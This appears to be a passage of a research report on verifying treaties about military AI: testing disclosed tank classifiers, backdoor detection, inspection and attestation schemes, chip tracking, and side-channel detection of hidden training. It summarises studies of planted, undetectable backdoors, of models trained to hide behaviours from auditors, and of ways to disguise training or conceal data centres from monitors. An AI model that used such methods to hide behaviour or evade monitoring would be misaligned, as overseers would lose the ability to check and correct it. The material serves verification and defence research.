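An army could also hand over the tank classifier itself. Inspectors would then have to find out whether it behaves as the army promised and whether the drones carry the same classifier, and they could not determine either from the learning code alone.

### Running the classifier on test pictures

Reinhold suggested checking a disclosed classifier with a test set. Suppose a treaty bans the classifier from marking a tank as a target when people are near it. Inspectors would collect pictures of tanks with people close by, run the classifier on them and count how often it marks the tank. They would also include pictures of tanks with no people nearby, because otherwise a classifier that never marks anything would pass.

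If the program breaks the rule in a fraction p of such scenes, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n random pictures without a failure. With 95% confidence, inspectors can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean run on 3,000 pictures therefore puts the failure rate below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

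Medical researchers use the same rule for the side effects of drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial in which nobody was harmed doesn't prove the drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they followed.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. If the army's drones filmed 50,000 such scenes in a month (an invented figure), the classifier could wrongly mark as many as 50 tanks and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million pictures without a failure. One failure in 3,000 pictures raises the bound to about 0.16%, so the treaty would have to state beforehand whether one failure is a violation.

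The bound also applies only to scenes like those in the test, so summer pictures are poor evidence of how the classifier performs in snow. Three thousand frames from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. And the army could train its classifier to do well on any pictures it had seen in advance, so inspectors would need to keep theirs secret until the army had committed to a fingerprint of the model.

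### Hidden behaviour

Random pictures are a poor defence against a backdoor, because they would almost never contain the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some hidden behaviour is practically impossible to find. A dishonest developer can alter a model so that, with a secret key, the developer can slightly change any input and get the answer it wants. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simple models, examining all the weights and the training data doesn't help either. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve in a reasonable time.

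The result for inspectors with full access applies to much simpler networks than a modern tank classifier, so it doesn't prove that every classifier can hide a behaviour from them. But it does show that testing finished models can't provide a general guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead, including the source of its random numbers, which is what training transcripts are for. They also find that adding random noise to every input can disrupt the hidden mechanism, but only if the user knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. A developer who expects the noise can plan for it.

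Inspectors are more likely to find hidden behaviour if it came only from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs contain the trigger, so the attacker can't plant a trigger that is too complicated to learn. An inspector with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training run and also learn which inputs contain the trigger.

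Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. With the simple key, the attacker and the inspector both did better as they got more examples, but neither beat chance with the hard key.

This is useful for allies who pool their footage and train their own classifiers, because an outsider who tampers with the footage has no other access to the model. It is less useful against a rival that trains its own classifier, because the rival can change the weights directly, which Kaneko's proof doesn't cover. The inspectors also need examples of the trigger, which in practice come from testers who find it by chance or from investigating an attack that used it.

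### What auditors have found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 and spent several years on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main ways to find a planted trigger in a finished model. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has a reference set of other models. On large models the traces become too faint to detect.

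Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to adapt them extensively. For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

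A tank classifier is therefore a better candidate for inspection than a model that advises generals. But to use weight analysis, inspectors would need a reference set of comparable classifiers that they knew to be clean, and probably only the army under inspection has many of those.

Reese and colleagues say that even when a trigger is found, nobody can yet be certain of removing it without damaging the model's normal performance. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that arise without anyone planting them when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who found that a classifier failed to detect people standing in smoke might therefore have trouble proving that the army had intended it.

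In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated auditor can find a language model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. The auditor, another language model, questioned each version at length and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

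Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of relatively easy models, but made almost no difference on a harder group. One such tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

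A 42% failure rate with the best tool would be a serious problem for a treaty, and the real rate might be higher. The auditor was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't show how often it would wrongly flag a model that had none. The success rate also depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. The best tool reached 86.6% on some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it lost most of its advantage on those that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confession. However, a stronger auditor might find more than the one tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

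Because the internal tools performed poorly, inspectors checking a language model may lose little by working through a sealed computer that answers their prompts without revealing the weights. For a tank classifier, they would want trigger inversion, which usually requires the weights, although this analysis could also run inside a sealed computer. Neither method would yet give the kind of proof that Fujimoto and Benz want, which experts on all sides would have to accept.

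### Mittelsteadt's inspection scheme

Testing the disclosed classifier, however thoroughly, would not help if the drones carried a different one. In a 2021 study, Mittelsteadt approaches this problem by asking what the onboard AI can control. Mittelsteadt treats a drone as a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release, and proposes that inspectors examine only those the treaty covers.

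A drone's verification zones are the parts that its owner opens to inspection and keeps free of secret technology. Everything else can be a quarantine zone, which inspectors don't enter and assume contains AI. For a rule that a human must decide to fire, the weapons-release subsystem would be a verification zone, and inspectors would trace every instruction that can reach it. If an instruction can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails because AI might be giving it. The drone passes if instructions can come only from a human source, through parts that inspectors have seen.

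The zones can be physically separate, with no wire between them, or a short program called a checkpoint can filter what passes. A checkpoint might let navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire. Inspectors can read a program this short, unlike a neural network. The tank classifier would stay in quarantine, and its owner would not have to disclose it.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that armies would have to redesign many systems, because today's subsystems are too closely connected to separate easily. Checkpoints could slow a drone down, and opening part of it to inspectors could help hackers. The scheme also suits a large drone that launches missiles better than a small one that attacks by flying into its target, because a checkpoint that blocked the small drone's AI from attacking would also have to block it from steering.

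Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of examining software. If the weapons-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt calls this a blunt method, best for deciding which systems need a closer look. AI chips come in many types and can be hard to recognise, and ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) instead treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. That inference is probably right for a heavy vehicle that has to react quickly, but Mittelsteadt's caution seems wiser for small drones.

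The rest of Mittelsteadt's scheme is meant to show that a system has not changed since it was inspected. Inspectors could store a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit, or fit a device that regularly hashes the code and transmits the result. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that someone might break the hash function and construct different code with the same hash, but he considers this immensely improbable. He points out that Bitcoin relies on such a function and that breaking it would be extremely profitable.

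A more practical difficulty is ensuring that the device hashes the program it is running. A computer rigged to cheat could store the approved file, report that file's hash and run a different program. Attestation, which engineers are developing mainly for data centres, addresses this problem if both sides trust the chip.

Code obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still runs but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it directly with what they find later. But Mittelsteadt reports an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that breaking the best methods of the time took about a day. Scrambled code also reveals some of the program's structure, and a rival could run it to find out what the program can do and where it fails.

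Finally, inspectors could monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off as they process code. A sensor would record the drone's normal pattern during an approved inspection and report any later departure from it. In DARPA-funded research, a nearly identical technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. The method protects the owner's secrets because the sensor wouldn't need access to the code, and the signals are too garbled to identify an algorithm.

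But the pattern changes as circuits wear out, and radar jammers and power lines can disturb it. Mittelsteadt also says that engineers still have to study how well the method works on machine learning. The sensor might detect an added program but miss a replacement classifier loaded as a new weights file, because the chip would carry out the same instructions with different numbers.

### Comparing answers

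Inspectors could also compare the disclosed and installed classifiers by giving both the same secret pictures. If their answers agree on 3,000 random pictures, the 3/n rule would put the disagreement rate below 0.1% for pictures of that kind. Inspectors would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips. They would also need to connect to the drone's own computer, because a spare supplied by the army might hold a different program.

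Zero-knowledge proofs can give stronger evidence that an answer came from a particular set of weights. They are probably too slow for a drone in flight, but inspectors could ask for one on the ground, provided they confirmed that the drone's own computer had given the answer.

### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that a program contains no autonomous option, because enabling one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a human had ordered it, rather than inspecting the software in advance.

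For each attack, the operator's console would record the video on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command, and send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command must come before the shot, and the hash in the second box shows that the weapon was in contact with that console.

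An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. If someone later suspected an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation could ask for the record and recompute its hash. Anyone who stole the collection of hashes would learn nothing about the fighting.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the scheme. Armies could send the hashes through a secure server and hand over the records some months after an attack, when they would no longer help the enemy. The organisation would investigate attacks chosen at random or those that look suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that would have needed an implausible number of operators. A drone that destroys itself would transmit its data to the console before impact. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record remote-controlled attacks.

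A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but the army could have staged the video beforehand. Even a genuine recording may show little more than the operator pressing a button. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An operator who approves every box the tank classifier draws would fail that requirement, but this would be hard to tell from the video. Jamming is another problem, because the weapon may have lost contact with the console by the time it strikes. A weapon without a glass box produces no record. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment.

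Kallenborn would also examine captured or crashed drones. Russia and Ukraine lose enormous numbers of them, and investigators can recover flight logs, images and sometimes software. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably chose its own target. Unlike in an inspection, the owner doesn't choose what investigators see in the wreckage. If they could extract the model's weights from a crashed drone, they could compare the weights' fingerprint with the one the army had declared. But military drones often have encryption or self-destruct mechanisms to prevent this, and an army that keeps its forbidden drones in reserve won't lose any until it uses them.

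### Updates after the inspection

An inspection of the tank classifier quickly goes out of date. If the army installed a new version every day, the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed would cover at most about 5% of the versions.

Continuous monitoring is the most direct answer. Lamberth and Scharre say it would need better technology and governments willing to accept permanent intrusion. Mittelsteadt's hashing device is one possible form, but a drone that transmitted its hashes in wartime could give away its position. The device could instead store the hashes and report them at the base, which would be safer but would delay the warning.

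Monitoring has to distinguish permitted updates from forbidden ones, but a changed hash can't show which kind has occurred because any retraining changes it. States could send each new classifier to a sealed computer, run the agreed tests and add its hash to an approved list, but this would delay every update. According to RAND, experience with electronic warfare shows the importance of quickly recognising that an enemy has defeated a system, withdrawing it and issuing a replacement. An army whose classifier has stopped recognising enemy tanks is unlikely to wait for international approval before using an updated version.

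Hardware that nobody can rewrite, such as read-only memory, is impractical for a whole classifier, but it could hold the part that shouldn't change, such as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint between the AI and the weapon. The army could then retrain its classifier every day while the fixed circuit blocked any command to fire that didn't come from a human. Inspectors would have to confirm that the circuit was in place and that no wire bypassed it. This looks like the most practical of the software checks, at least for large drones, but it wouldn't control what the classifier recognises.

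The other answer is to limit features that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre's list includes size, weight, power, endurance and payload. A software update can't add a bomb bay or double the weight a drone can lift. Altmann would ideally ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could confirm from the outside that a vehicle had no guns or weapon mounts. He admits it is too late for that, since around 40 countries have armed drones, so he suggests exchanging photographs and basic measurements of each type, as European states already do for tanks.

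Limits on payload would work better for large aircraft than for small drones. Soldiers can attach a grenade to a drone made for filming weddings, so a treaty limit low enough to restrict such weapons would also cover many civilian drones.

### What a disclosed model gives an opponent

A rival that obtains the tank classifier can photograph its own tanks under nets, cages and fresh paint, run the pictures through the classifier, and adopt whatever keeps the classifier from detecting them. Without the classifier, it would have to learn what works from the tanks it loses, and it might not know which of those tanks the software had found.

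The weights make the search faster. The arithmetic used in training can also give the slope of the error with respect to each number in the picture, which shows what to change in order to fool the program. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains

224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers

and one backward pass through the model gives a slope for every one of them. Someone who could only submit pictures and read the probabilities would need about 150,000 attempts to estimate the same slopes by changing one number at a time. There are more economical methods, so the practical difference is smaller. A camouflage pattern also has to work from many angles and in bad weather, which no amount of access to the weights guarantees.

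The *AuditBench* results suggest that access to a model's weights doesn't always give a large advantage. In those tests, the best method that used only prompts beat every method that used the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well auditors could find habits planted in language models. An army looking for camouflage has a different task, so their percentages can't be converted into a number of lost tanks or wasted missiles.

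TrojAI's findings are more worrying for a classifier's owner because, as Reese and colleagues note, opponents may be able to exploit natural trojans just as they would planted ones. Trigger inversion, which an inspector would use to look for a forbidden behaviour, could therefore also help a rival find weaknesses that the army doesn't know about. For example, if the classifier had learned to expect tracks in the mud behind every tank, the rival could sweep the tracks away to avoid detection.

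A sealed computer can limit the damage, depending on what it reports. If inspectors submitted 3,000 pictures of their own tanks in different disguises and received an answer for each, they could rank the disguises. With a single pass or fail for the whole set, they would learn almost nothing about any one picture. The army would still want to check the pictures for disguised tanks before the test, but the inspectors would want to keep the pictures secret, so a third party or an agreed program might have to check them. A single result also makes a failure harder to resolve, because the army can't see which picture caused it and may accuse the inspectors of running an unfair test.

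The army could instead disclose the classifier and then quickly retrain it on different images. The new version would probably share some of the old one's weaknesses, particularly if it kept much of the old training data. The more the army changed the classifier, the less the rival would gain from the disclosed copy, but the drones would then no longer carry the version that the inspectors had tested.

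## Engineering studies of limits on AI chips

An army would find it harder to swap ten thousand chips between two inspections than to swap a classifier. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, gives reasons to monitor AI computing, including its physical size and governments' ability to keep chips from a buyer.

States could limit chips in three ways. A limit on ownership caps how many chips a country may buy, make or keep. A limit on clustering caps how many chips may be connected. A limit on computation caps the size of a training run without restricting the hardware. This last limit would harm the civilian economy least, because data centres could go on serving customers. It is also the hardest to verify, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

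### How much computing a model needs

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and estimate it with a simple formula:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since it spends part of the time waiting for data. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common unit in these proposals. If they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform

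10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on total compute just by counting chips, because an owner with half as many chips can perform the same number of operations in twice the time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes measuring the electricity that reaches a data centre and using it to estimate the operations performed there. This rough check would give inspectors a total, but they still wouldn't know whether it came from one large training run or many small ones.

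The tank classifier needs far less. Suppose that training takes 25 billion operations per picture and the army passes 90 times through 1.3 million pictures:

25 billion × 1.3 million × 90 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

At the same utilisation, one such chip finishes this in about two hours. With all 5 million frames in Ukraine's collection, it would need about eight hours.

The large run takes ten million times as much compute as the classifier, so no realistic cap would cover software that finds targets. A cap could slow or reveal the training of the largest models, which armed forces want for planning and advising commanders. But it would also apply to the civilian companies that train most of these models.

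### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check large runs without seeing anyone's data. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The design works like this:

1. Governments track every new data-centre chip from the factory onwards and keep a directory of who owns it, including resales and losses.
2. Firmware, the software built into each chip, occasionally copies the model weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of them. In Shavit's worked example this happens about once every ten days, at random moments, so the owner can't prepare for it.
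3. The owner keeps a training transcript for every run.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, where they compare serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides replay parts of it on a small cluster that both trust, and a program there checks whether the run kept to the rules.

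Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, but one slice may be enough to identify the training run that produced it. A slice contains at least millions of numbers that are nearly unique to that run, and Shavit thinks an owner would find it very hard to invent a different training history that produces the same numbers. An owner who refused to supply a training transcript would look guilty, like a company that withholds records from a financial auditor.

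Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and asked how many checks would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. The answer was about 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes

232,000 ÷ 1,000 = 232 inspectors

which is fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller runs are much more expensive to catch. With 10 million H100s, finding a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 2.4 million checks a year, or a quarter of the entire stock. The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, which Shavit defends on the ground that a smaller excess adds little to a model's abilities.

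Shavit acknowledges several gaps in the system. Firmware can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Older chips lack the necessary security features. In 2023 nobody had a dependable way to detect transcripts forged by a government willing to spend extra compute, and experiments since then have only partly solved this. The system also would not prevent some harms from small models, such as vision software for terrorists' drones.

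### What works now and what engineers must build

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that inspectors could start with almost no new technology. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These steps would verify where the chips are but reveal little about what they compute. More generally, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, provided governments are willing to grant that access.

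To limit what chips compute, Scher and Thiergart like slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly internally but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could still carry a chatbot's answers, but not the stream of corrections that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. A more ambitious option is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

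*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that would each fail for different reasons. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside equipment, such as network taps and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could start on the human layers soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses staff for their loyalty. The technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until engineers solve several research problems, including how to build small computing clusters that two rivals can both trust.

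In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that algorithms improve quickly and that armies use AI for secret work. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and one jointly checked data centre to analyse the evidence. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, which are more relevant to the tank classifier, the same five years would improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

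*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states could manage the first two tasks because, as a last resort, inspectors who are unsure what a data centre is doing can have its power cut, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. The paper does not discuss the legal and commercial objections to these measures. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the difficult part between rivals.

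| Study | Possible with existing hardware | Still to build | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Records of chip owners, checks of serial numbers | Logging firmware, reliable transcript checks, a trusted cluster | About 232 inspectors for 10 million chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips, cameras in data centres | Secure processors, trusted data centres | Under two years for one processor design |
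| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, sensors, trusted clusters | Depends on research funding and trials |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Monitoring hardware, a jointly checked data centre | About five years for data-centre rules |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Finding most openly built large sites, tracking new chips | Ways to find small or concealed sites | Costs rise as the compute limit falls |

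The dates assume that governments fund and staff the work, and the estimates aren't independent because the technical tasks overlap. The costs are less clear. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% surcharge on training much more readily than a 20% one, but no one knows yet which figure a finished system would be closer to.

### Attestation and the cryptography announcement

Security features inside chips usually depend on attestation, which works only if nobody without the chip's secret key can forge its signature. The signature's security rests on an assumption about which mathematical problems computers can't solve.

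On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some assumptions of this kind are wrong. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

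Whether anyone can forge an attestation depends on whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use, which the companies haven't said. The statement also gives no reason to think that hash commitments have failed, since they rely on a different kind of function.

The possibility that a chip's signing method will fail matters for the design of a treaty that might last decades. Manufacturers often fix part of this method in the hardware. If it failed, a state might be able to forge reports from millions of chips already in service, and inspectors would have to go back to visiting data centres. New chips could use the post-quantum standards, which both companies now plan to adopt in the first half of 2027. Designers could also make the signing method replaceable, but any means of replacing it would also need protection from tampering.

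Sound mathematics alone wouldn't make attestation safe. Shavit reports that hardware specialists generally believe an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the secret key the main danger for chips that report their own location.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which no processor needs the trust of both sides. A gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hashes all the traffic. It also changes the parts of each message, and the timing, that the data centre's owner could use to hide information. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that they receive only hashes. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the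 owner to supply the matching data to a sealed facility.

The gateway is meant to make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables. It would not stop the training itself, and inspectors would still have to watch the doors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap for arms control, but the device is only one component of a system that would also need the sealed facility and a reliable method of replaying the records.

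### Detecting training from a chip's electric current

Engineers have tested some of the outside sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment with a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The probe recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Using only these traces, a classifier separated training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the moment when the chip updates the weights.

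*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the same team then disguised training in four ways. Its detector still caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught only 48% to 88%, until a second test that looked for individual weight updates raised detection to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) looks for training in the readings that a chip already reports about itself, so it needs no extra equipment. The method reached 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, but one way of disguising the training cut detection to 43%. An owner might also falsify the readings, which is harder when inspectors use their own probe.

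Kimpson's detector learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Most detectors learn what forbidden training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, Kimpson's detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

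One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if the rate held, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

Inspectors could monitor a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips trigger alarms at the same time, as should happen during a large run. No one has tested either approach at that scale. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights and did not test the detector against an owner who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

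The monitor's weak point is its recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some legitimate activity, the monitor may sound almost constantly, but inspectors would at least know that something is wrong. If the owner manages to contaminate the recording with training, the monitor can miss hidden training. In one faulty set-up, where the alarm threshold came from work that the detector had never learned, it missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson suggests testing whether the monitor reacts to known training. That check exposed the faulty set-up but would not expose every contaminated recording, so inspectors would need to control the chip while they make the recording.

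### The thresholds in a draft treaty

Most of these studies leave the size of the limit to negotiators, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with numerical limits. The treaty's purpose is much wider than controlling military AI. It would stop anyone, civilian or military, from building AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

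| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with advance notice, approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Connected chips with more power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored buildings |

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared buildings. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

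The limits on clustering and computation support each other. Scher and colleagues estimate, on fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the clustering limit could therefore do some training that ought to be monitored, but banned training would be impractically slow.

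The draft also includes an exchange of algorithms and training data. Before any run in the middle band, a government or company would have to open all its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, under supervision, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American defence laboratory would thus need a Chinese official's approval to train a mid-sized model. The draft lets sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but states have refused inspections over this kind of exposure. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages.

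The tank classifier needs about 3,000 times less compute than the lowest threshold. Scher and colleagues give image recognition as an example of obviously safe software that their definition of AI should not cover. They were concerned with superintelligence rather than weapons, but their example shows that a treaty against the first might do little about the second.

The example run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be 30 times over the ban. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with higher thresholds, one banning runs from 10^25 FLOP and two from 10^27, so experts' proposed thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

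### Finding a secret data centre

A government that wanted to break such a treaty would probably leave some chips out of its declaration. Its rivals' chances of noticing would depend mostly on the number of chips. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, often including towers that look unusual on a building of its size. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

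Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study using public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also unreliable for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred chips.

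Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks of an agreement. They consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000.

These estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that, in the worst case, a large data centre on the seabed could escape detection completely once it was running. Rivals would have a better chance of spotting it during construction or maintenance if they were watching the ships that lay power cables and the yards that build pressure vessels. A concealed site that isn't detected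 during construction may therefore stay secret until after Nitze's deadline.

This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Tracking works best for new chips, because so few factories make them, but the world already has a large stock. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

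Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips of the speed used in the formula could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a hundred times as much as the example run. This is a maximum because it assumes that one government has all the chips and can connect them in secret. Even a tenth of them would be enough to seriously violate any of the proposed limits except the two at 10^27.

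The larger stock also requires more inspectors. With 20.2 million chips instead of 10 million, and Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, the number rises from 232 to about 470.

### How better algorithms and new ways of training weaken a limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years:

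10,000 × (1/3)^3 ≈ 370

The same project would have shrunk from a site satellites can probably find to one they probably can't. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. It matters less if two governments only want warning of each other's most ambitious projects, as in Daley's proposal, because those projects will probably remain large. If they want to prevent anyone from gaining a certain ability, they have to keep lowering the limit, and finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible.

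Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research on AI algorithms too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher can work out an idea without a data centre, so a ban on research would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scientists would also fiercely resist it.

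Developers could also spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small sites. Harack and colleagues simply assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would be hard to run if each site had to stay below a low treaty limit. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each, and any technician might reveal it. This argument is persuasive for hidden sites but weaker for a group of declared medium-sized data centres, which have a legitimate reason to exist and to employ technicians.

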